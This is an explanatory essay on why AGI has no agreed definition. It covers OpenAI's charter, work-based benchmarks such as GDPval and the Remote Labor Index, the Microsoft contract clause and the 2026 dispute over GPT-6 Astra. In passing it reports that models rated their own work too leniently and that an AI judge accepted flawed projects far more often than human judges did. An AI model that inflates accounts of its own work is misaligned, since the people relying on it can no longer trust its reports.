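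Specialisation and generality may be less opposed than this dispute suggests. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra played the maze game by writing one program to find its way, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Each program, like Deep Blue, was built for a single task. In Chollet's terms, the programs were skills and the intelligence lay in producing them, so a system could use a specialised program for protein folding and still be general, provided it could build that program when it needed one.

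## Definitions based on paid work, and the contract that depended on one

OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do rather than by how quickly it learns. Its charter, published in April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, so the meaning of the term had large financial consequences.

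The charter also promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as AGI.

### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

A system that drafts a contract in a minute is not "highly autonomous" if a lawyer has to collect the documents, explain the deal and check every clause. But "highly" can't mean "entirely", since most lawyers have supervisors too. OpenAI does not specify how long a system must work alone or how often a person may step in.

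Because OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", a collection of narrow programs could satisfy it. One program might drive lorries, another read X-rays and a third prepare tax returns. With enough such programs, AI could outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI presumably meant that each system has to be general, but the definition does not include that condition.

"Outperform humans" could mean work better, faster or more cheaply. A translation program that costs a thousandth as much as a professional translator but makes three times as many mistakes outperforms her on cost but not on quality. The definition also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison. Since it is about work, the natural baseline is the people who do each job for a living.

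A definition that requires a system to outperform people at "most" paid work needs to specify how work is measured. It could be measured by occupations, tasks, hours worked or wages earned, and these can give different answers.

"Economically valuable work" is the vaguest phrase. Parents do valuable work without pay when they look after their own children, while nurseries charge for much the same work. Some paid work is valuable because a person does it. For example, computers have outplayed every chess grandmaster for decades, but people still pay to watch grandmasters rather than computers.

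OpenAI has also used other wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A highly intelligent system that no business could rely on might meet that description but not the charter's. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in April 2026 without defining AGI, and wrote of putting "truly general AI" in people's hands.

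### Does physical work count?

Suppose that desk work makes up 45 per cent of an economy by value and hands-on work the other 55 per cent. Suppose also that a system beats people at all the desk work but can do none of the hands-on work. The first two rows of the table describe that system, and the last two describe slightly different ones.

| What counts as work | What the system does better than people | Share | Verdict |
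|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | All the desk work | 45 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Desk work only | All the desk work | 45 of 45 | AGI |
| All paid work | All the desk work, plus driving worth 6 per cent of the economy | 51 of 100 | AGI |
| Desk work only | Slightly over half the desk work | 23 of 45 | AGI |

If physical work counts, a system that is better than every accountant, lawyer and programmer still does not meet the charter's definition. It would if it could also do about a tenth of the hands-on work. Driving might be enough, and driverless vehicles are well ahead of robot hands. If physical work does not count, a system could meet the definition by outperforming people at 23 per cent of the work in the whole economy. The first reading therefore requires AI to take on more than twice as much work as the second, and the charter does not settle which is right.

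The charter refers to economically valuable work without restriction, which favours counting physical work. Anyone who reads it as excluding physical work should say "most desk work", because a reader who hears that AI outperforms humans at most valuable work will naturally think of nurses and builders too.

### The employment test

In 2005, before OpenAI existed, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal and treats Steve Wozniak's coffee test as a special case of it.

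Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. This avoids a problem with "most", because knowing that machines can do 30 per cent of jobs is informative whether or not anyone calls that AGI. He also thought human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". This phrase is close to the charter's, but he required machines only to do the work, not to outperform people at it.

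Nilsson argued that researchers should build general-purpose, "educable" systems, which start with a limited set of built-in abilities and can then learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each job. A collection of narrow programs would not fit his idea, however much work it did. The charter's wording leaves out the ability to learn.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, adopted Nilsson's aim as a practical goal for the field. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a complete and detailed measure of AGI. They used IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of what to avoid. Engineers could not have moved Watson into insurance or call-centre support just by teaching it the new job. They would have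 had to reprogram much of it, which Adams and colleagues compared to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has turned the idea into an actual test. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it the Turing-AGI Test:

1. The test subject, which is either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom.
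2. A judge designs several days of work, which nobody reveals to the subject beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way.
3. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

A developer cannot easily prepare an AI for a job that the judge has not yet invented, and an AI that forgot its training from one day to the next would do badly. The test therefore measures learning and memory as well as skill. It excludes manual work because the subject works like a remote employee.

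Ng does not specify how many jobs an AI has to pass. A narrow system might succeed at call-centre work alone, so a convincing result would need many judges and a wide variety of jobs. It is also unclear whether the "skilled human" should already know the job or learn it during the test alongside the AI. An experienced operator would be much harder to match than a clever newcomer.

Ng hopes the test will counter exaggerated claims. He has met high-school students who avoid certain fields because they expect AGI to make study pointless, and CEOs who plan around abilities that he doubts AI will have in the next year or two. He would welcome a competition in which every system failed.

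### How other companies describe the goal

OpenAI's main rivals have mostly described the goal without mentioning paid work. Google DeepMind's researchers compare AI with skilled adults on a range of mainly non-physical tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred the term "powerful AI" to AGI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and has every tool a remote worker would have. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

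Amodei sets a far higher standard for ability than OpenAI's charter, but he does not require manual work, while the charter leaves open whether it counts. If it does, a system could meet his description and still fail the charter's. A system slightly better than the typical worker at most jobs would satisfy the charter but fall far short of the Nobel-level ability Amodei describes.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2024 that he had no short definition of AGI, and in July 2025 he set the company a different goal, "personal superintelligence", to help individuals achieve their own aims. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was sceptical of companies that declared their own AGI milestones. In a February 2025 podcast he proposed watching instead for economic growth of around 10 per cent a year. Growth is hard to fake, but it is also affected by other things and would come late,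 since businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

### A moving target

Another difficulty with economic definitions is that successful AI changes what work is worth. Suppose people spend $100 billion a year on work, including $60 billion on work that a new AI does better than people. By value, the AI outperforms humans at most work. Competition then cuts the price of the automated work to a tenth, so the same amount costs $6 billion, while the remaining work still costs $40 billion. The automated work is now 13 per cent of the total, so the AI no longer outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, although it is as capable as before.

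If customers spend the $54 billion they have saved on new services that need people, the automated work's share falls to 6 per cent. But its share returns to 60 per cent if the lower price leads customers to buy ten times as much of that work.

New work seems to appear as AI spreads. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* argues from the history of the technology that AI will first transform work and create new tasks, some for people alone and some for people and machines together. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

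One solution is to fix a list of jobs and their values at a certain date, which OpenAI's charter doesn't do. Statisticians use a similar method when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The definition then stays the same, but the list becomes outdated. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so under a list from that year, tractors and combine harvesters would have gone much of the way towards outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

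### GDPval

OpenAI has built a test that covers part of its definition. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. They started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of the country's economic output, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60 per cent of its official tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. GPT-4o classified the tasks.

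Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client from a price list and a set of international standards. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and decide which is better or call a tie. The main published results use 220 of the tasks.

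In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives the top score in February 2026 as 74 per cent, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60 per cent outright and tying another 14. AI therefore outperformed human professionals on these tasks more often than not. Someone who took "economically valuable work" to mean well-specified desk tasks, and allowed a person to prepare them, could argue that OpenAI's definition had already been met.

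The comparisons are less precise than the percentages suggest. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The 220 tasks also involve only 208 of the 1,470 official job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. When graders re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they considered most of it usable or better than the human's. But they rated about 29 per cent of it bad or worse, including about 3 per cent that would have been catastrophic in real life, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. A firm might reasonably prefer an employee whose work is slightly worse on average but never catastrophic.

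The effect on working time was much smaller than the speed of the models might suggest. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the expert checked its work and redid whatever was not good enough:

- The expert alone needs 404 minutes.
- GPT-5 needs about 4 minutes, and checking its work takes the expert 109.
- GPT-5's work failed to win in 61 per cent of cases, and redoing those tasks adds an average of 246 minutes.
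- The total is about 360 minutes, so the work goes 1.12 times faster.

A better model would save more because the expert would redo fewer tasks. But even if the model's work were always good enough, checking it would limit the gain to less than a factor of four unless the expert learned to check faster or decided to trust the model.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. It compares models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means Astra would win about 44 per cent of their contests. Astra had worked on each task for 24 steps, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped too early.

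On another Artificial Analysis test, which simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol. Sol did better on tasks lasting a day, so neither result can be generalized to all office work.

### Whole projects

Tests of complete jobs give much lower scores. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. An AI gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as being at least as good as the freelancer's.

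When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026, though Clark (2026) gave the figure as 16.1 per cent at the time in *Import AI 464*. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83 per cent, a gap of one project.

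Part of the improvement came from better tools. The testers now give each model up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises the work as a demanding client would. They added the critic because the models judged their own work too leniently.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and shapeless. Evaluators had to open the 3D file to notice this. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of people, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.25 per cent that people accepted. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

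The index also shows why a definition that uses "most" should specify whether work is measured by number of projects or by value. The median project cost the client $200, but a few expensive ones bring the total to about $144,000. An AI that completed the cheaper half of the projects would have done 120 jobs worth at most $24,000, which is no more than a sixth of the total value.

Much of the difference between these scores and GDPval's comes from the kind of work. The freelance projects are mostly visual or audio, such as animation, product design and music, and models are weaker at these than at text. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length is not the main reason. They could finish some coding and digital art in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does fairly quickly.

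Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law that each take experts about two hours. The AI has to find what it needs in folders that also contain duplicates and material from unrelated projects. In February 2026 the best model scored 30 per cent, less than half of the top GDPval score at the time, although the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter. The percentages are not directly comparable because an AI marks the APEX-Agents answers against a checklist, but the extra files probably account for some of the gap.

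How a test is run can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests routine business processes, while Artificial Analysis gave it 69 per cent on its own version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 per cent on the first and 60 per cent on the second. A claim that AI can do a certain percentage of office work therefore means little without the details of the test.

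### From tasks to jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not mean AI could replace the people who do this work. They would expect workers to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Their main reason is that somebody has prepared every task in advance. The AI receives a full brief and the right files, works alone and hands in one result. An employee often has to find out what the boss wants, notice that an important file is missing and change direction after a meeting.

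Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting their instructions to 42 per cent of the original length, omitting details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Newer models are better at identifying missing information. On a Scale Labs test of whether an AI can do this and ask a useful question, the best model scores about 80 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scores 65. These are good results for software, but a colleague who failed to ask in one case out of three would need supervision. No model passed Hong's trial at Epoch AI, which also suggests that models still need supervision.

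An AI's score on a set of tasks also doesn't determine how many workers it can replace, because that depends partly on the size of the firm. Suppose bookkeepers spend nine-tenths of the week on tasks that AI does better, and the rest phoning suppliers about confusing invoices, which only a person can do. A firm with ten bookkeepers could keep one to make all the calls and let the other nine go. A firm with one bookkeeper would still need someone, though for fewer hours.

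It matters whether "outperform humans" refers to ability or to what has happened in the labour market. Patwardhan and colleagues tested ability because adoption is slow, noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Their approach can give early warning of changes in the labour market, but it leaves out everything a job involves beyond a list of tasks.

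### The clause in Microsoft's contract

The arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's public statements on the subject. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

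The purpose was to keep AGI under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose mission was to make it benefit everyone. Under the structure that OpenAI described on its website in 2023, the nonprofit's board would use the charter's definition to decide when the company had attained AGI. That year, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying investors their capped profits, parting ways with them and going back to running the company for humanity. In his scenario, the investors could do nothing because they had agreed to these terms.

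The charter's wording is hard to use as a contract condition because the two sides could disagree about whether it had been met. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion.

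The reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to make a forecast, not just count past earnings. Profit is also a poor test of intelligence. A narrow system extremely good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do every human job might earn much less if several companies sold equally good ones and competition drove down the price. The figure depended on how much investors had put in and what returns they had negotiated, not on what AI can do.

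The companies changed the procedure in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

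A panel is harder for either company to control than a decision by OpenAI's board. But the announcement did not specify the experts' standard, so two equally competent panels could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model if only one of them counted manual work. The panel also would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition.

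On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that removed the issue. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *The Verge* agreed.

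| Date | What depended on AGI | Who or what would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | Not specified in the announcement; later, OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | The same rights | Whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods | OpenAI, then a panel of experts |
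| February 2026 | The same | The same |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, this no longer affected what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have started a process that put Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk, and lawyers would have had good reason to argue over the wording of the definition.

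### AGI in law

Lawmakers face the same difficulty as the two companies, and important laws on advanced AI avoid it by using other terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many different tasks competently. The definition does not require them to match human abilities, so the models behind ordinary chatbots qualify. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A regulator can check that number without defining intelligence, but it measures the computing used in training rather than the model's abilities. As methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models below the threshold.

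The US government has made the vocabulary more confusing. An executive order of September 29, 2026, told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changed the name but not the legal definition of AI. In official documents, the term now covers all AI, including spam filters, whereas researchers reserve it for AI far beyond human ability.

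## Why no single definition has been agreed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within about a week, some well-informed people had said that it was AGI, others that it was not, and others that nobody could tell because the term was too unclear. They had largely the same test results, so the evidence alone does not explain why they disagreed.

### The claims and the replies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He made no official declaration, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any effect in a contract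 and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman had been just as imprecise about AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

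In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang had already announced this twice. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post did not mention that test, and nobody has shown that Astra could pass it.

Forrester reports that Gary Marcus called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In his first notes on the model Astra, copied into a forum thread called *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus described its success on the ARC games as "great and impressive" but expected it to have many problems with open-ended work.

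Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right. In HumanSightBench, Astra failed about a third of the visual questions that people had answered correctly, though those people were not eight-year-olds.

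Two pioneers of the AGI field, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, also said no, for other reasons. Goertzel said a creative spark was missing. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better after reading far less than the whole internet. Bach's complaint about efficiency is fair, but a machine that learns and reasons much better than people is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

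Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra was AGI either, but her reason was that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. More test results could change Walsh's mind, but Johnson would first need someone to explain what the tests were supposed to establish.

### What had been tested

On September 10, the AGI Society, the research association behind the field's yearly conference, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

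The results varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

Astra had no results on some other tests. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain through its design. This test has become less useful because the designers of a large neural network can seldom explain in detail how it produced anything.

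The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is therefore much stronger evidence about OpenAI's research than about whether Astra is AGI.

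### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI and was more optimistic about progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it, including what it only implies.
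3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
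9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. In early 2025, forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the website Metaculus put his chance at 17 per cent.

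Forrester objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and a reader of the original post had made the same complaint about the seventh, eighth and ninth. AI must complete eight of the ten tasks for Brundage to win the bet, so even if it managed the other seven, it would still have to produce prize-winning work of some kind. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

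The bet is nevertheless a better test than most, because people who disagree about how fast AI is advancing agreed in advance on the tasks, the pass mark, the deadline and the means of judging. The judges will still face some awkward decisions. For instance, AI's recent proofs come closest to completing the ninth task, but that task uses the Nobel Prize as its standard, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

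### One model, eight verdicts

The table applies eight definitions to Astra as it was in autumn 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Astra | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Attempting almost any task described in words | AGI, like the chatbots of 2023 | None |
| First of four stages (Forrester) | Tool-building, self-learning and collaboration in one domain | AGI, barely | Connected tasks that last for days |
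| Seven capabilities (McKinsey) | Physical as well as mental skills | Not AGI | Tests of Astra controlling a robot |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult at most tasks | Undecided | An agreed list of tasks |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100 points out of 100 | Probably not AGI, because of its memory | A published score |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | Skills other than games |
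| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Not shown; it fails most whole freelance projects | Results for most occupations |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Eight of the ten | Undecided | A ruling by the judges |

More testing could fill some of these gaps, and someone could give Astra the full set of mental-ability tasks within weeks. But no result in the fifth row would change the verdict in the first row, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never required a perfect score or a lasting memory. Even with complete evidence, the table would probably still contain both verdicts.

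### Explanations for the disagreement

A simple explanation is that "human level" does not refer to any particular humans or tasks. Majumdar argues that people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point, and calls it a sociological comparison rather than a definition. Johnson made a similar complaint about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans".

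Disagreement over which humans to compare AI with is only part of the explanation, since a committee could quickly choose a baseline. Even if everyone agreed on a 40-year-old who had finished secondary school, Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to know what the AI remembers the next day, ARC Prize how fast it learns, and an employer whether it can do the job.

A deeper cause is that people want the term for different purposes. Aguilera Briones compares three well-known approaches (Google DeepMind's levels, the score based on psychological tests, and Chollet's measure of learning) and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one. Similarly, the size of a city can mean its population, which matters for planning a water supply, or its area, which matters for planning a bus route.

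If purpose matters this much, people who share a purpose should find it easier to agree on a definition, even when they disagree about other things. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is a small piece of evidence for this. They have opposite expectations of AI, but both needed a list that judges could apply, and they produced one. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a condition for a contract and reportedly settled on a sum of money, which psychologists would not accept as a definition of intelligence.

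Many critics think the term remains vague because companies benefit from that. Fortune (2026) reports the view that companies can easily create excitement by announcing progress towards a milestone nobody can define. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to go public. Nvidia had supplied the chips that trained Astra.

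These interests probably help explain why neither Brockman nor Huang committed himself to a test, but they are a weaker guide to who will say what. OpenAI had a strong contractual reason to declare AGI while Microsoft's rights depended on such a declaration, yet it made none. Brockman spoke up only after the clause was gone. Huang's announcement did not obviously help Nvidia, whose shares fell 2 per cent the next trading day.

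Commercial interest also cannot explain why academics disagree about what general intelligence is. Four of them argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI already exists. Marcus and two colleagues responded in the same journal that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world, as he describes in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

People who think that AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. Musser recounts how the field redrew the boundary between machines and people after each success at chess, Go or conversation, to keep the two apart. Forrester accuses Marcus of this personally, saying he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then "shifted the debate" to the ten tasks.

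He and Brundage agreed on their tasks before *A Definition of AGI* appeared and long before Astra, so he did not invent a harder test after seeing the model. But he has endorsed two standards, and the one he cited in September requires work that a person would not have to do to meet the other.

Changing a test can still be fair. Deep Blue showed that a narrow program could win at chess, which was a good reason to drop chess as a test. A change is suspicious when nobody can explain what was wrong with the old test, or when the only objection is that a machine has passed it. ARC Prize's position is defensible because it warned before Astra's success that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

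Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Huang's standard in March was a billion-dollar company, and in September he gave no standard. Musser suggests that the leading companies are now trying to remove the distinction that earlier researchers kept redrawing.

The last explanation is that a precise definition of AGI is not needed until researchers get close to building it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the problem to driving from Edinburgh to London. The driver can set off without deciding whether "London" means the old financial district or everything inside the ring road, because the route is the same for the first several hours. The difference matters only near the end, when one passenger says they have arrived and another says they have an hour to go.

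The history of AI fits this. Deep Blue would have had the same result under every definition in the table, so in 1997 nobody had much reason to choose between them. Results began to differ with the language models of 2023, which met the easiest definition and failed the rest. The comparison also implies that the argument will fade once a system meets even the strictest definitions, which could take a long time if one of them requires manual dexterity.

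These explanations support one another. People use the term for different purposes. Vague phrases such as "human level" used to hide those differences, but AI has now advanced far enough to expose them. The money at stake intensifies the dispute and gives some of those involved a reason not to resolve it.

### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the name "essentially contested concepts" for terms that people never stop arguing about, such as democracy and art. Two people may know all the facts about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. One cares most about whether voters can remove the government, the other about whether citizens have an equal say. Neither will simply give up the word, because calling a country a democracy also praises it.

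Aguilera Briones argues that AGI shares several features of such concepts:

- **It expresses a value judgement.** To call a system generally intelligent is to credit it with something important.
- **It has several parts.** Memory, learning, reasoning and useful work all seem relevant, and people weigh them differently.
- **It is open to revision.** New systems, such as fluent chatbots with poor memories, force people to reconsider what they meant.
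- **The rivals know that it is contested.** Each side uses this to its own advantage.

AGI only partly fits Gallie's account. He also required rival users of a concept to recognise a shared example from which it derives, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since most definitions compare machines with people, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, and Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention humans.

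A sceptic could reply that there is no deep dispute here, just one term with several meanings, like "bank". One way to check is to stop using the term and see what disagreement remains. If a system that learns as efficiently as a person were called a "learner", and one that outperforms people at most paid work a "worker", ARC Prize and OpenAI could agree that Astra is a promising learner and not yet a full worker, and most of their disagreement would be gone.

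The remaining question would be which of these deserves the attention, money and alarm that people attach to AGI. That question is about values, so Gallie's idea does seem to apply to it. Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement by itself. Aguilera Briones also points out that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, and that such an announcement can affect investment, regulation and research budgets.

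### What wording does to forecasts

Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about two milestones, and they published the results in a journal in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, described the survey as the most recent large one available in early 2026. The table gives the median dates for the two milestones, alongside those from the survey a year earlier.

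| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years sooner |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years sooner |

A teacher who is 30 in 2026 will be 51 in 2047, and should consider changing careers if that date is right. The same teacher would be 120 in 2116, so that date would leave the problem to future generations.

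The 69-year gap is odd, because the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The survey told people in both cases to consider what would be feasible and ignore how fast it was adopted, so RAND's explanation that full automation also requires businesses to use the technology doesn't seem to explain the gap. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of jobs with many responsibilities, such as surgeon or judge, while "task" made them think of something a program could do quickly.

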